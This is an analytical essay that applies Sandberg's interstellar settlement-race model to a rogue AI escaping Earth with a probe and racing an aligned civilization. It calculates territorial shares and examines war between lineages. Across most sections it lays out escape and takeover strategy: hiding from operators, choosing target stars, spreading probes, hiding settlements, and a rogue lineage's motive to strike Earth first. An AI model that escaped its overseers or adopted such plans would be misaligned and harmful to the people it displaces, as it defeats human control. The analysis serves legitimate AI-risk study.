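In Sandberg's model, a group controls matter of total mass R and can turn mass into energy without loss, which is the best physics allows and far better than any known engine. It makes a fraction f of the matter into fR/m probes, each of mass m, and turns the remaining (1 − f)R into energy to launch them.

The energy a launch takes depends on the Lorentz factor, written γ, which measures how close a speed is to that of light. It equals 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the probe's speed and c is the speed of light. A probe at rest has a γ of 1, a probe at 87% of light speed has a γ of 2, and γ grows without limit as v approaches c. A probe's energy of motion is (γ − 1)mc², so launching the whole fleet takes (γ − 1)fRc². The group has (1 − f)Rc² to spend. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f, and therefore

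v = c√(1 − f²)

| Share of matter made into probes | Lorentz factor | Speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 44% |
| 50% | 2 | 87% |
| 27% | 3.7 | 96% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 99.995% |

The formula does not depend on the total stock R, so a group that puts half its matter into probes can launch them all at 87% of light speed, whether it owns an asteroid or a galaxy. A larger stock allows more probes at the same speed, or the same number at a higher speed. For a fixed number N of probes of mass m, γ = R/(Nm), so doubling the stock doubles γ.

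Sandberg also considers targets at different distances. A group that wants to fill a sphere as early as possible should send its nearby probes more slowly and use the saved energy to speed up those bound for the edge, so that all arrive together. He finds that the outermost probes can approach light speed only if the group puts no more than about 27% of its matter into probes. At that ratio, the mass of the solar system, Sun included, would supply about 54,000 tonnes of probes for each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. Sandberg prints a figure ten times smaller, but his formula gives 54,000 tonnes.

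### What sets the speed ceiling

By this formula, a group with enough matter and energy could get a probe as close to light speed as it liked. The limit on speed comes from what happens to the probe after launch.

Braking takes the most matter and energy. With a perfect engine that turned all its fuel into a beam of light, a probe must weigh at least 3.7 times its payload to stop from γ = 2, and 19.9 times to stop from γ = 10. Such an engine may be impossible. One design would annihilate electrons and positrons in front of a mirror to make the beam, but Semyonov (2020), in *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight*, points out that the resulting gamma rays have wavelengths shorter than the gaps between atoms. No known material would reflect them. With the fusion engine that Sandberg gives as a weaker alternative, the probe must weigh about 64,000 times its payload to stop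 from γ = 2.

Extra matter and energy make probes only slightly faster, because the required ratio of a probe's mass to its payload grows so quickly with speed. If a group makes its fusion-braked probes a hundred times heavier without adding payload, Sandberg's formula gives a rise from 80% to only 93% of light speed in the highest speed from which they can stop. The launch takes about 250 times as much energy.

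A magnetic sail would save the fuel a craft needs to stop. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) describes such sails and similar electric ones, but even with lighter materials than any now available, they would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, so only an already massive craft could carry one. Very light sails pushed by lasers from home, the main alternative to nuclear rockets, have no way to stop.

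Dust limits how fast lightweight probes can travel. Sandberg assumes that a probe breaks up if a grain hits it with more energy than the binding energy of its material, about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. For a grain of 2.5 micrograms, which he considers a plausible hazard, his formula limits a 30-gram probe to 13% of light speed, a one-kilogram probe to 63% and a ten-kilogram probe to 97%. Extra matter allows higher speeds because it can serve as shielding. But the probe also has to stop the extra mass, and Sandberg finds that for heavy probes the braking limit usually makes the dust limit irrelevant.

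At lower speeds and over short distances, dust looks manageable. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, studied a gram-scale craft flying to Alpha Centauri at 20% of light speed. They found that dust would wear away about half a millimetre of its surface, perhaps up to 1.5 millimetres, and recommended a graphite shield one to three millimetres thick. *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (2023) gives a similar thickness, 1.4 to 3 millimetres, while Bailer-Jones suggests about a centimetre. These are all calculations, and Bailer-Jones notes that nobody has yet tested dust impacts even at 5 to 10% of light speed.

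The thin gas between the stars also heats a fast probe. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12.2, or about 99.7% of light speed. A metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could reach γ = 96, because it meets less gas relative to the surface area that radiates its heat. The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, also slows a probe. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, calculated that this drag becomes serious only near γ = 10⁸, so a probe would meet every other limit first.

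### Why the richer group wins

Suppose two mature groups leave the same place at the same time, and one has more matter. The richer group can send probes of the same mass to the same targets and use its surplus to make them faster. If it has twice the resources and the poorer group's probes fly at γ = 2, the richer group's probes fly at γ = 4, or 97% of light speed. They arrive about 45 days earlier for each light-year travelled, or some 12,000 years earlier over the width of the Milky Way. The poorer group gets nothing because the richer group arrives first everywhere.

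This result requires the richer group to know what its rival is doing. A poorer group could send fewer, faster probes. With a tenth of its rival's resources, it could reach almost a tenth of the targets first by ignoring the rest, if the rival spread its own resources evenly. The richer group could take those targets back by moving resources towards them, though it would miss some others at first, but only if it knew which ones to defend. Sandberg concludes that secrecy and unpredictable choices would matter a great deal in such a race.

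Once both sides' probes reach the speed ceiling, spending more resources on acceleration no longer helps, but a group can still send more probes to each target and hope that one survives when the rival's fail. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets, with the odds set by the ratio of the groups' resources. If one side has nine times as much as the other, the poorer side would win about one contested target in ten. The richer group can also occupy the safe targets, leaving the poorer one to gamble on risky targets or risky probes.

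The lottery applies only if both sides arrive at nearly the same time. If the rogue lineage has a century's lead and both sides fly at the speed ceiling, the aligned fleet gets only the targets where every rogue probe has failed. With two rogue probes per target, each with a 60% chance of arriving, that would be 16% of targets, however many probes the aligned civilization sent.

A poorer group can also leave early and in secret, at the risk that later ships overtake it. Sandberg allows for this when he concludes that the group with the most resources wins "unless it is surprised".

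### Gathering nearby resources first

A group with fewer resources can also gather more before it sets out. In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The first has 80% of a solar system's resources, flies at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The second can reach only 55% of light speed, so a direct flight would take 361 years. Instead, it first settles the stars around it, then uses everything it has gathered for one fast trip.

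The gathered stock grows with the cube of the time spent, because the settled region is a sphere that expands in every direction. Let v₂ be the second group's speed, and let ρ be the amount of usable matter per unit of volume, which Sandberg sets at 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year. After t years the group holds

R₂ = (4π/3)ρv₂³t³

If the second group launches N probes of mass m, they leave with Lorentz factor γ = 1 + R₂/(Nm), where R₂ is the available energy in mass units. Each year spent gathering energy delays the launch by a year, but the available energy rises eightfold whenever the gathering time doubles. At best, the second group arrives after 214 years, 26 years ahead of its rival. By the formula, this takes about 12 years of gathering, after which the probes leave at about 99% of light speed.

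If the group gathers for less than seven years, its probes are still too slow to arrive first. If it gathers for more than 40, it cannot arrive first at any speed, because even light takes 200 years to cover the distance and the rival arrives after 240.

The example assumes that settlers can use new resources as soon as they reach them. A delay of 40 years, his own estimate, would use up the whole window. If the nearest useful star were as far away as Proxima Centauri, 4.25 light-years, the second group would need about eight years to get there and 40 to build, which would be too late to win a race of 200 light-years.

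The delay also slows the growth of the settled region. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) gives the speed of a settlement front as d/(d/v + b), where d is the length of each hop, v is the probe speed and b is the rebuilding time. With 10-light-year hops at 55% of light speed and 40 years of rebuilding after each, the front advances at 17% of light speed. The group would then control about 3% of the volume that Sandberg's formula assumes.

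Neither correction matters much over longer distances. At 99% of light speed, the second group's probes gain about 71 days per light-year on a rival flying at 83%, so they make up a 48-year delay in about 250 light-years. After 2 million light-years, they would be almost 400,000 years ahead. The group also doesn't need a large region, because a single star can power launches to every galaxy within range. Sandberg calculates that even an extreme γ of 10⁸ would require harvesting a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed for γ = 2.

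Sandberg calls the first group's direct flight a major strategic mistake, because the group could have used its faster ships to claim the same nearby stars and then launched from them. He recommends that even a species without competitors gather some matter and energy early, until its probes can reach the speed ceiling. If the first group had already been flying at that ceiling, the second would have gained no speed by gathering and would have lost every year it spent doing so.

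### When one competitor is a single probe

A rogue launch breaks several of Sandberg's assumptions. The two sides do not start together, they may not have mature technology, and the aligned civilization may not know where its rival has gone. The rogue's resources also grow during the race, from one craft at departure to a whole star system after arrival. Separately, Sandberg assumes that nobody can take a claimed system by force.

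A small stock of matter and energy is more likely to limit the rogue to a slow probe than to prevent it from launching one. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on how an AI-run industry might spread through the galaxy unnoticed, considers a ten-kilogram seed probe travelling at 1% of light speed. It argues that launching one such probe a year would take far less than present industrial capacity. Each probe's kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in half a day. But the probe would take a thousand years to travel ten light-years, which would give the aligned civilization that long to prepare.

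A faster launch is much harder to do with a small stock, or in secret. According to Bailer-Jones, a ten-gram laser sail needs only about 11 gigawatt-hours to reach 8.5% of light speed. But the energy has to arrive within minutes, before the beam spreads too wide. That would take something like a 100-gigawatt laser and a telescope array about a kilometre across, and the sail still could not stop. The most powerful long-running lasers today produce about one megawatt.

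A heavy probe doesn't need the laser, but it needs a great deal of fuel. In the 1970s, the British Interplanetary Society designed Daedalus, a fusion rocket of more than 50,000 tonnes that would carry 450 tonnes past a nearby star at 12% of light speed. Freitas's 500-tonne replicator would be a similar load. Bailer-Jones explains that a rocket that also has to stop needs the square of the mass ratio of one that only flies past, which for Daedalus implies a launch mass of roughly 5.6 million tonnes. An AI hiding from its operators could hardly assemble that near Earth. It would need a far lighter replicator or have to accept a much slower trip.

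The rogue AI is short of matter and energy only until it reaches its first star. Stopping there amounts to the gather-first strategy, whether or not the AI planned it that way. On the earlier figures, a probe that flew there at 11% of light speed could be launching ships at 99% about 130 years after it left. Even if the aligned civilization had responded at once with a fleet at 83%, the rogue's new ships would overtake that fleet after about 700 light-years. A prompt response below the speed ceiling would therefore secure only nearby space, unless a faster second wave followed it.

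From then on, the aligned civilization's extra matter and energy help more if the replicator is heavier. With Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator and antimatter brakes, launching probes to every reachable galaxy at 99% of light speed takes 2.3 hours of one Dyson swarm's output, so a lineage with one star can do it almost as quickly as a civilization with a thousand. With a 500-tonne replicator, the same launch takes 4,390 years with one star and 44 years with a hundred. At the stellar density Sandberg uses, about a hundred stars lie within 18 light-years of the Sun, so a civilization that used its head start to settle them could finish its launches long before a rogue lineage that still had only one star.

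Surprise could cancel much of this advantage, mainly by delaying the response. Hiding the destination would help the rogue less. Suppose again that the rogue probe flies at 11% of light speed, and the aligned civilization sends probes after it at 99%. If they leave 100 years later, the rogue can reach first only the stars within about 12 light-years, or about 30 systems at Sandberg's density. The aligned civilization could easily send probes to all of them. If they leave 1,000 years later, the number rises to about 32,000, and a Dyson swarm could still power enough probes to reach them all. But every one of those systems may by then have had centuries to build and launch probes of its own.

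The lineage could also hide after it arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilization could settle a galaxy discreetly with light probes and small solar collectors on a few planets, and that this would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. They are thinking of observers who have no reason to search, but an aligned civilization that knew about the launch could watch the nearest stars, and a full Dyson swarm around one of them would visibly dim it.

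The warning would come late, because most of the construction in their scheme happens in its last few years. Light from a finished swarm ten light-years away would take ten years to reach Earth. If the lineage launched at the ceiling as soon as the swarm was complete, an aligned fleet that left when Earth first saw the swarm would reach each distant galaxy up to 20 years after the lineage, depending on the galaxy's direction. To arrive first, the aligned civilization would have to launch before it saw any evidence that the rogue probe had survived.

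## How territory divides between the rogue and aligned lineages

Once a rogue lineage settles a nearby star, it and the aligned lineage can launch at the same distant galaxies from bases a few light-years apart. Which lineage wins each galaxy depends on when each base launches and which one is closer. Sandberg starts both sides of his race at the same place, and Olson starts his civilizations in different galaxies, so neither gives a figure for this case. The formula and shares below are new calculations based on their models, not published estimates.

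### The formula

Suppose all probes fly at speed v, a fraction of the speed of light. The rogue probe stops at a star a light-years away, rebuilds for b years, then launches probes at every distant galaxy. The aligned civilization launches probes at the same galaxies from the Sun, D years after the rogue launch. Whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, assuming defence is easy. Suppose also that space does not expand and that the galaxies are much further away than the rogue's star.

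*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) models a civilization that spreads from galaxy to galaxy at a constant rate, because it restores its speed at each one and its stops are very short compared with its flights. If the rogue and aligned lineages both spread this way and stop equally often, they differ only in what happened in the first few decades, which is a reason to ignore everything that happens later. Leaving out the expansion of space then changes how far each lineage can go, but not which one arrives first.

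Let L be the distance from the Sun to a galaxy, and let θ be the angle between the galaxy and the rogue's star as seen from Earth. The galaxy is about L − a cos θ light-years from the rogue's star. The rogue's probe reaches it after

a/v + b + (L − a cos θ)/v

years, and the aligned probe after D + L/v years. Since L/v appears in both times, the distance to the galaxy makes no difference. The rogue lineage arrives first if

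a(1 − cos θ) < v(D − b)

The galaxies that meet this condition fill a cone around the direction of the rogue's star. A cone that extends θ degrees from its centre line covers (1 − cos θ)/2 of the sky, and on large scales galaxies lie evenly across the sky. The rogue's territorial share is therefore

s = v(D − b)/2a

where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1.

A rogue probe travelling at half the speed of light reaches a star 10 light-years away in year 20. With Sandberg's 40 years for rebuilding, its base launches in year 60. If the aligned fleet leaves in year 30 at the same speed, it passes that star in year 50, while the rogue lineage is still building. The rogue lineage then keeps only that star system, because the aligned fleet reaches everything beyond it first.

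If the aligned fleet leaves in year 50, the rogue lineage takes the quarter of all distant galaxies that lie within 60 degrees of its star. The fleet leaves ten years before the rogue's probes, but it has to fly 20 years longer to reach the galaxies directly behind the rogue's star. If the fleet leaves in year 80, when the rogue's probes could reach the Sun, it loses every distant galaxy.

| Response delay | Star at 10 light-years, probes at 50% of light speed | Star at 10 light-years, probes at 99% | Star at 4.25 light-years, probes at 50% |
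|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45 years | 13% | 25% | 29% |
| 50 years | 25% | 50% | 59% |
| 60 years | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 80 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between the two limits, each year of delay forfeits v/2a of the distant universe, or 2.5 percentage points in the first column of results. By Ord's figures, a civilization without rivals loses about one part in 5 billion for each year it waits. A year of delay therefore forfeits more than 100 million times as much when there is a rival, but only for a period of 2a/v years, or 40 years in this example.

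### When the first probe is slow

The formula assumes that the rogue's first probe is as fast as its later ones. A probe that an AI builds in a hurry would probably be slower. If it flies at speed u, its base launches in year T = a/u + b, and the share becomes

s = 1/2 + v(D − T)/2a

The two sides split the distant universe equally if they launch in the same year. At 11% of light speed, the median Metaculus forecast, the rogue base launches in about year 130. If all later probes fly at 99% of light speed, the aligned civilization loses almost nothing if it launches before about year 120, and it loses every distant galaxy if it launches after about year 140.

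A 20-year window is narrow compared with the uncertainty about the response delay, which could be a few decades or many centuries. The expected loss is therefore close to the probability that the aligned civilization launches after the rogue base does. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 1,000 years, so that it is as likely to fall below 100 years as above. The delay then has about a 44% chance of exceeding 130 years, so the expected loss is also about 44%. Very few outcomes are near that average.

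### How long each side takes to build

The rebuilding time is one of the least certain numbers in the formula. It can be estimated by counting how many times the industry has to double. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, machines turn half of Mercury into solar collectors. A 500-tonne replicator would have to double about 58 times to reach that mass, so a rebuilding time of 40 years implies one doubling every eight months. If each doubling took ten weeks, rebuilding would take about 11 years.

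A commenter on the forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the growth of a whole economy matters more than how fast anyone builds a Dyson swarm. Anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and would have to expand as fast as possible or fall behind. If that is right, the technology that lets the rogue rebuild faster also lets the aligned civilization respond faster.

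The response delay is then the W years before work on the launchers begins plus the years needed to build them. If the aligned civilization takes as long to build its launchers as the rogue lineage does, and the rogue's first probe is as fast as its later ones, the building times cancel and the share becomes vW/2a. In the first example, the aligned civilization would lose 2.5% of the distant universe for each year it spent noticing the launch, recovering from the attack and deciding what to do, and would have lost all of it after 40 years.

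Existing industry would give the aligned civilization some room for delay. If it could start with a billion tonnes of machinery that can copy itself, it would need 21 fewer doublings than a 500-tonne replicator, which would save about 14 years at eight months per doubling. But most of today's machinery cannot copy itself, and little of it is in space. A civilization that had just fought off an AI might also be unwilling to build the automated industry that the fastest response requires.

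*Relativistic Colonization*, another forum essay, proposes that probes copy themselves in flight, as Olson's do, so that they can settle an entire galaxy at once. A lineage that did this would not have to stop to rebuild, but the copies would share their parent's forward motion. If they could move sideways at only a tenth of their forward speed, they would spread over a cone covering about 0.25% of the sky. If both sides' probes travelled at the same speed, the rogue lineage would keep that cone no matter how quickly the aligned civilization responded. To reach the rest of the sky soon, some of the copies would still have to stop near home.

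### A probe aimed at Andromeda

A misaligned AI might send its only probe straight to Andromeda, where pursuers would have more trouble finding it. With a = 2.5 million light-years and v = 0.5, the window in which control of the distant universe shifts from one lineage to the other lasts 10 million years instead of 40 million.

If the aligned civilization took 1,000 years to respond, it would lose about one part in 10,000 of the distant universe. It would lose 1% if it took about 100,000 years, and half if it took about 5 million. For all that time, the rogue lineage is a single probe in flight that cannot multiply until it lands, so the aligned civilization can settle galaxies in every other direction.

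The rogue lineage would not take all of Andromeda either. If the aligned fleet launches a probe to every star there 30 years after the rogue launch, the probes arrive before the lineage has finished its first rebuilding, so it keeps only one star. If the fleet leaves 1,000 years after the rogue, the lineage takes the stars near its landing point and a widening column behind them, about 7,000 light-years in radius at a distance of 50,000 light-years.

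An AI that wanted territory would therefore choose a nearby star, even though the aligned civilization could search nearby stars more easily. A star 100 light-years away would be a compromise between gaining territory and avoiding discovery. At half the speed of light, an aligned civilization that took 50 years to respond would then lose 2.5% of the distant universe, compared with 25% for a star 10 light-years away. With the star at 100 light-years, it would lose half only if it took 240 years to respond.

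### When the speeds differ

If one side's ships are faster, the formula no longer applies to distant galaxies, because the difference in flight time grows with distance while the head start stays fixed. Suppose the aligned fleet leaves after 1,000 years and flies at 51% of light speed, while all rogue ships fly at 50%. The rogue lineage arrives first at places within about 24,000 light-years of the Sun, and the aligned civilization arrives first everywhere else. The aligned civilization would have rogue settlements on every side, but would still win nearly all of the reachable universe.

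A prompt response saves very little if the rogue ships are faster. If the aligned fleet leaves after 30 years at 50% of light speed and the rogue ships fly at 51%, the aligned civilization arrives first only within about 250 light-years in the direction of the rogue's star and about 1,250 light-years in the opposite direction. At equal speeds, the same response would confine the rogue lineage to one star system.

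Partial shares at the greatest distances therefore require the two lineages to travel at almost exactly the same speed. A ten-year lead lasts to the edge of the reachable universe only if their speeds agree to within about six parts in ten billion, a hundred times more closely than a 1,000-year lead requires.

Chance delays would blur the boundary too. If each side makes 100 stops on the way to a distant galaxy, and the length of each stop varies at random by about five years, each side's total travel time would vary by about 50 years. A side with a ten-year lead would then win only about 56% of the time, while a side with a 200-year lead would almost always win. The cone in the formula describes nearby galaxies well, but further out a lead of a few years gives only slightly better than even odds. A lead of centuries is still decisive there if the average speeds are equal.

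### Expansion by short hops

The model also assumes that each base can launch directly at distant galaxies. A lineage with less capable ships might only reach neighbouring stars, stopping to rebuild at each one. With 10-light-year hops at half the speed of light and 40 years of rebuilding, each hop takes 60 years and the frontier advances at a sixth of light speed.

The second formula still works if w, the speed of the frontier, replaces v:

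s = 1/2 + w(D − T)/2a

Slow frontiers make the outcome less extreme, because neither side can quickly get around territory that the other already holds. The rogue base again launches in year 60. If the aligned civilization's first ships leave in year 30, it loses about 25% of the stars in the contested region, instead of a single system. If they leave in year 80, it loses about 67% instead of everything. It loses everything only if they leave in year 120 or later.

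The direction of the rogue's star determines which part of the galaxy it takes. The formula treats the frontier as a smooth surface, but a real frontier consists of separate stars, each a stepping stone to the stars beyond it. At the density Sandberg uses, about 17 star systems lie within 10 light-years of the Sun. If the aligned civilization sent probes to 16 of them on the day the rogue probe left for the 17th, the rogue lineage would get nothing under the smooth formula. In practice it might take about a seventeenth of the galaxy, or 6%, because the aligned ships would have to go around its star. If rogue probes reached five of the 17 first, its share would be nearer 29%.

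Lineages that can only make short hops cannot cross the gaps between galaxies, so they divide only the Milky Way. If one side later learns to make longer flights, the equal-speed formula for distant galaxies applies from that date, with both sides launching from every star they hold.

### One probe or many

An AI that could launch ten probes could send each to a different star, and each star would become a base with its own cone of sky. If the stars lay in random directions at the same distance, and each base alone would take a share s of the distant universe, then n bases together would take 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. In the first example with a 50-year response, one base takes 25% and ten take about 94%. With a 45-year response, ten bases take about 74%.

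More probes also protect the expansion against failure. If each had a 40% chance of surviving the trip and setting up a base, the expected share after a 50-year response would rise from 10% with one probe to 65% with ten sent to different stars. Sending all ten to the same star would make it almost certain that at least one succeeded, but the expected share would be just under 25%. An AI that expected a response in that period would do better to spread them out.

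A rogue lineage with ten probes would still have to rebuild before launching again. If the aligned fleet left in year 30, it would pass all ten bases before any of them could launch, and the rogue lineage would keep ten star systems. The rebuilding time protects the aligned civilization because the rogue lineage has too few craft to send one to each galaxy.

The AI could avoid this delay by sending a probe directly to every galaxy. An aligned fleet launched even a year later at the same speed would then reach each galaxy a year too late. But in Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, this takes at least 116 million probes at half the speed of light, before allowing for losses. Launching that many would require something like a Dyson swarm, and the aligned civilization would be unlikely to survive in a solar system whose Sun the AI had enclosed. So if the aligned civilization does survive, the AI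 has more plausibly launched only one or a few probes, and the time they need for rebuilding is part of the time the civilization has to respond.

### A rival that reaches a star unseen

An online forum post examines a similar race between two AI systems that leave Earth with different amounts of industry. The writer argues that the stronger AI can win everywhere if it detects its rival's fleet and learns where it is going, because it can send faster ships to the same star. If the weaker fleet escapes notice, it may settle a system and use its material to send out more ships. The two sides could then split the galaxy in proportions that are hard to predict.

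In the writer's example, one side takes the star Wolf 359 and the other takes the rest of the stars at similar distances. At equal speeds, the side holding Wolf 359 would have the advantage at stars closer to it than to its rival's bases, and the writer gives Ross 154 as one such star. The geometry matches the formula, but Ross 154 is a poor choice because it is about 10 light-years from the Sun and 15 from Wolf 359. If the rogue lineage held Wolf 359 and all ships flew at half the speed of light, a fleet sent directly from the Sun would reach Ross 154 first unless it left after about year 66.

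The formula also makes the division more predictable than the post suggests. A hidden rogue base would take the same share of distant galaxies from any star at a given distance, though in different parts of the sky. After a 50-year response at half the speed of light, a base 4.25 light-years away takes 59% of the distant universe, whereas one 20 light-years away takes 13%. But the aligned civilization can limit its losses without finding the base. If it sends its fleet to every distant galaxy before the rebuilding time has passed, the rogue lineage gets almost nothing at equal speeds, whichever star it chose.

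The writer also expects automated industry to grow faster, doubling in less than a year, perhaps in weeks. At ten weeks per doubling, the lineage would need only about 11 years to rebuild. The aligned civilization would then have to respond within 11 years to avoid any distant loss, and in the first example it would lose everything distant after 51 years instead of 80. Finding the probe early would matter more, because the aligned civilization would have little time to prepare its own fleet.

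### If the aligned civilization never launches

A lineage with no competitor takes everything within its reach, which Olson and Ord estimate at perhaps thousands of superclusters, the largest groupings of galaxies. In their model, only another expanding civilization or the expansion of the universe stops its spread.

In the model, each civilization's territory grows as a sphere. If two civilizations start in the same galaxy and expand at the same speed, and the second starts late enough, its sphere always lies inside the first one's. With a rogue star 10 light-years away and probes at half the speed of light, the cutoff is 80 years after the rogue launch. A response after that gains none of the distant universe, unless the later ships are faster or can take settled places by force.

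The cases below start with the greatest loss. Unless a row gives other values, the rogue probe stops at a star 10 light-years away, all probes fly at half the speed of light, rebuilding takes 40 years, and whoever arrives first keeps the territory.

| Case | What the rogue lineage takes | Assumption that decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| The aligned civilization never launches | Everything its ships can reach | No competitor ever leaves Earth |
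| The aligned fleet leaves after 80 years or more | Every distant galaxy | The response takes longer than the rogue's flight out, rebuilding and return |
| The aligned fleet leaves after 30 years, but rogue ships fly at 51% of light speed | Almost everything beyond about 1,250 light-years | The rogue ships are faster |
| Ten rogue probes reach ten stars, and the aligned fleet leaves after 50 years | About 94% of distant galaxies | The AI launches several probes in different directions |
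| The aligned fleet and the rogue base both launch in year 60 | 50% of distant galaxies | Both sides launch in the same year |
| The aligned fleet leaves after 50 years | 25% of distant galaxies | The response takes ten years longer than rebuilding |
| Both sides travel only by short hops, and the aligned ships leave after 30 years | About 25% of the Milky Way | Neither side can cross between galaxies |
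| The rogue probe flies straight to Andromeda, and the aligned fleet leaves after 1,000 years | About 0.01% of distant galaxies | The lineage cannot multiply until it lands |
| The aligned fleet leaves after 1,000 years, but flies at 51% of light speed | Part of the Milky Way, out to about 24,000 light-years from the Sun | The aligned ships are faster |
| The aligned fleet leaves after 30 years | One star system | The response takes less time than rebuilding |

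## Whether the first arrival keeps what it takes

Every share in the previous table assumes that whoever lands the first probe in a galaxy keeps that galaxy permanently. This is true only under defence dominance, when holding a settled place takes fewer resources than capturing it.

### Destroying resources rather than surrendering them

Sandberg assumes that nobody can take claimed resources by force, because a defender could threaten to destroy them. A mature civilization can turn matter into energy, so a defender facing defeat could convert its own territory and let the energy escape into space. The invader would have spent resources on a war and gained nothing. If a star system holds ten times the resources needed to invade it, the defender can make the invasion a net loss by destroying more than nine-tenths of the system's resources.

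The defender must be able to carry out the threat. Sandberg's mature civilizations could, but a settlement with just a Dyson swarm can only collect starlight. A star like the Sun turns about 0.07% of its mass into light over its main-sequence lifetime, so the settlement could wreck its own machines but the invader would still get the star. The threat therefore protects old settlements much better than new ones.

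The defender must also be willing to burn its own territory. An AI that values matter only as raw material loses nothing by burning territory it is about to lose anyway. An aligned civilization would be burning places where its people live, and it might prefer to surrender if the invader would spare them. A threat to burn territory is therefore more believable from the rogue lineage, so even a much stronger aligned civilization might win back little of what the lineage had taken.

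Sandberg allows one exception, for an invader with goals other than resources. The aligned civilization could be that invader. If the rogue lineage filled its territory with suffering minds, people elsewhere might fight a war to stop it, even if they expected to gain no usable territory.

### War between two mature galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an analysis of war between two civilizations that each control a galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. Rob Wiblin presented it in a 2026 video for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. He puts the two sides in neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart, and considers three kinds of weapon that known physics allows.

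If the attacker's Dyson swarms all fired lasers together, they might put 10³⁵ watts on a target the size of a planet. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would need about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but that doesn't follow from his figures.) The target would get no warning, because the first light to arrive would be the beam itself.

The attacker would have trouble aiming, because it sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can predict where stars and planets will be, but a habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second just after the attacker's last view of it could be 17 light-years from its expected position. A beam wide enough to cover the whole region where the habitat might be would be about a thousandth as strong as sunlight on Earth.

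A projectile moving at nearly the speed of light avoids this problem because it can look for targets and steer as it approaches, and it needs no explosive. But it travels more slowly than light, so a defender who saw one launched from Andromeda at 90% of light speed would have about 280,000 years to prepare. The defender could deflect the projectile instead of destroying it, because space is so empty that a small sideways push makes it miss. A laser can give that push by melting part of the surface, which also blinds the projectile's sensors.

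An invasion fleet has the worst prospects of the three. It must carry everything it needs to brake, and its exhaust points for thousands of years at the people it is trying to surprise. The survivors then face an entire galaxy's industry, with their own supplies millions of years away. Wiblin thinks such fleets would be useful only late in a war, against a defender that other weapons had already crippled.

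On this analysis, an attacker would use up far more resources than it could hope to win, so whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it. Wiblin adds that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by leaving its neighbours alone. He concludes that a settlement phase of a few million years will decide almost entirely who owns what. That timescale is right for one galaxy and its neighbours, but by Ord's figures, probes will still be arriving at the edge of the reachable universe tens of billions of years from now.

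*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of Millidge's physics, lists nine objections but accepts that his conclusion probably survives them. One objection is that laser beams spread as they travel, so mirrors about 1,000 kilometres wide would be far too small. The standard formula supports this. At a wavelength of one micrometre, light from such a mirror would cover a spot 29 million kilometres in radius after 2.5 million light-years. The spreading makes moving habitats safer but does little to protect planets, since 10³⁵ watts spread over the spot would still blow Earth apart in about six hours.

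The critique also disputes that deflecting projectiles takes little energy. It estimates that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile aside in the last light-hour of its flight would take about 10²⁰ joules. That is roughly a millionth of the energy needed to launch the same projectile at 90% of light speed, and a Dyson swarm around a star like the Sun collects that much in less than a millionth of a second. By the critique's own estimate, then, the defender has the advantage if it can see the projectile coming.

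A better objection is that Millidge assumes two equal sides, which the critique calls circular. His analysis does allow that a young or careless civilization could suffer terrible damage, because its industry would sit around stars and planets, where an attacker would aim. A prepared one would have moved into billions of habitats on random orbits, each carrying its own fuel, and would have built sensors to find any enemy replicator that slipped through. The other exception is an attacker that values destruction for its own sake, although Wiblin thinks it could often get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating.

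### Neighbouring stars before either side is ready

In the first century after a rogue launch, neither side would be mature, and they would be light-years apart rather than millions of light-years apart. Wiblin notes that the defender's advantage grows with distance. Most of that advantage disappears at the distance of a nearby star.

Suppose the rogue base is ten light-years from Earth. Its information about the solar system would be 20 years out of date when its beam arrived. A habitat that had changed its speed by one kilometre per second would be at most about four times the Earth–Sun distance from where the rogue lineage expected it. The area that a beam has to sweep grows with the square of the distance, so hitting that habitat would take about 60 billion times less energy than from Andromeda. The 1,000-kilometre mirror that was too small to use between galaxies would focus its light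 on a spot about 115 kilometres in radius. The warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed would shrink from 280,000 years to 13 months.

Wiblin thinks humanity is as vulnerable now as it will ever be, because it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. He isn't alarmed, since no civilization has destroyed Earth in the past billion years, which makes an attack in the next thousand unlikely. By then humanity could have backups on random orbits around the Sun. A rogue launch would remove that reassurance by putting a potential enemy nearby within decades.

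In the first example of the previous section, the rogue base could launch ships at distant galaxies in year 60. If it had finished a Dyson swarm by then and could use it as a laser, a beam fired that year would reach Earth in year 70. With a star as bright as the Sun and no losses, the beam would deliver enough energy to boil the oceans in about ten seconds. Most nearby stars are red dwarfs, but even one with a thousandth of the Sun's output would need only about three hours. An AI that wanted only resources would have a motive to attack, since doing so would remove its one competitor before that competitor could defend itself.

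The aligned civilization could do the same to the rogue base if it finished its own swarm first. It would not need to know which star the probe had chosen, because it could aim at the planets of every nearby system in turn. A replicator on a small comet would be much harder to hit. But a civilization that struck early might reduce the rogue share to almost nothing, even if it could not yet send a fleet.

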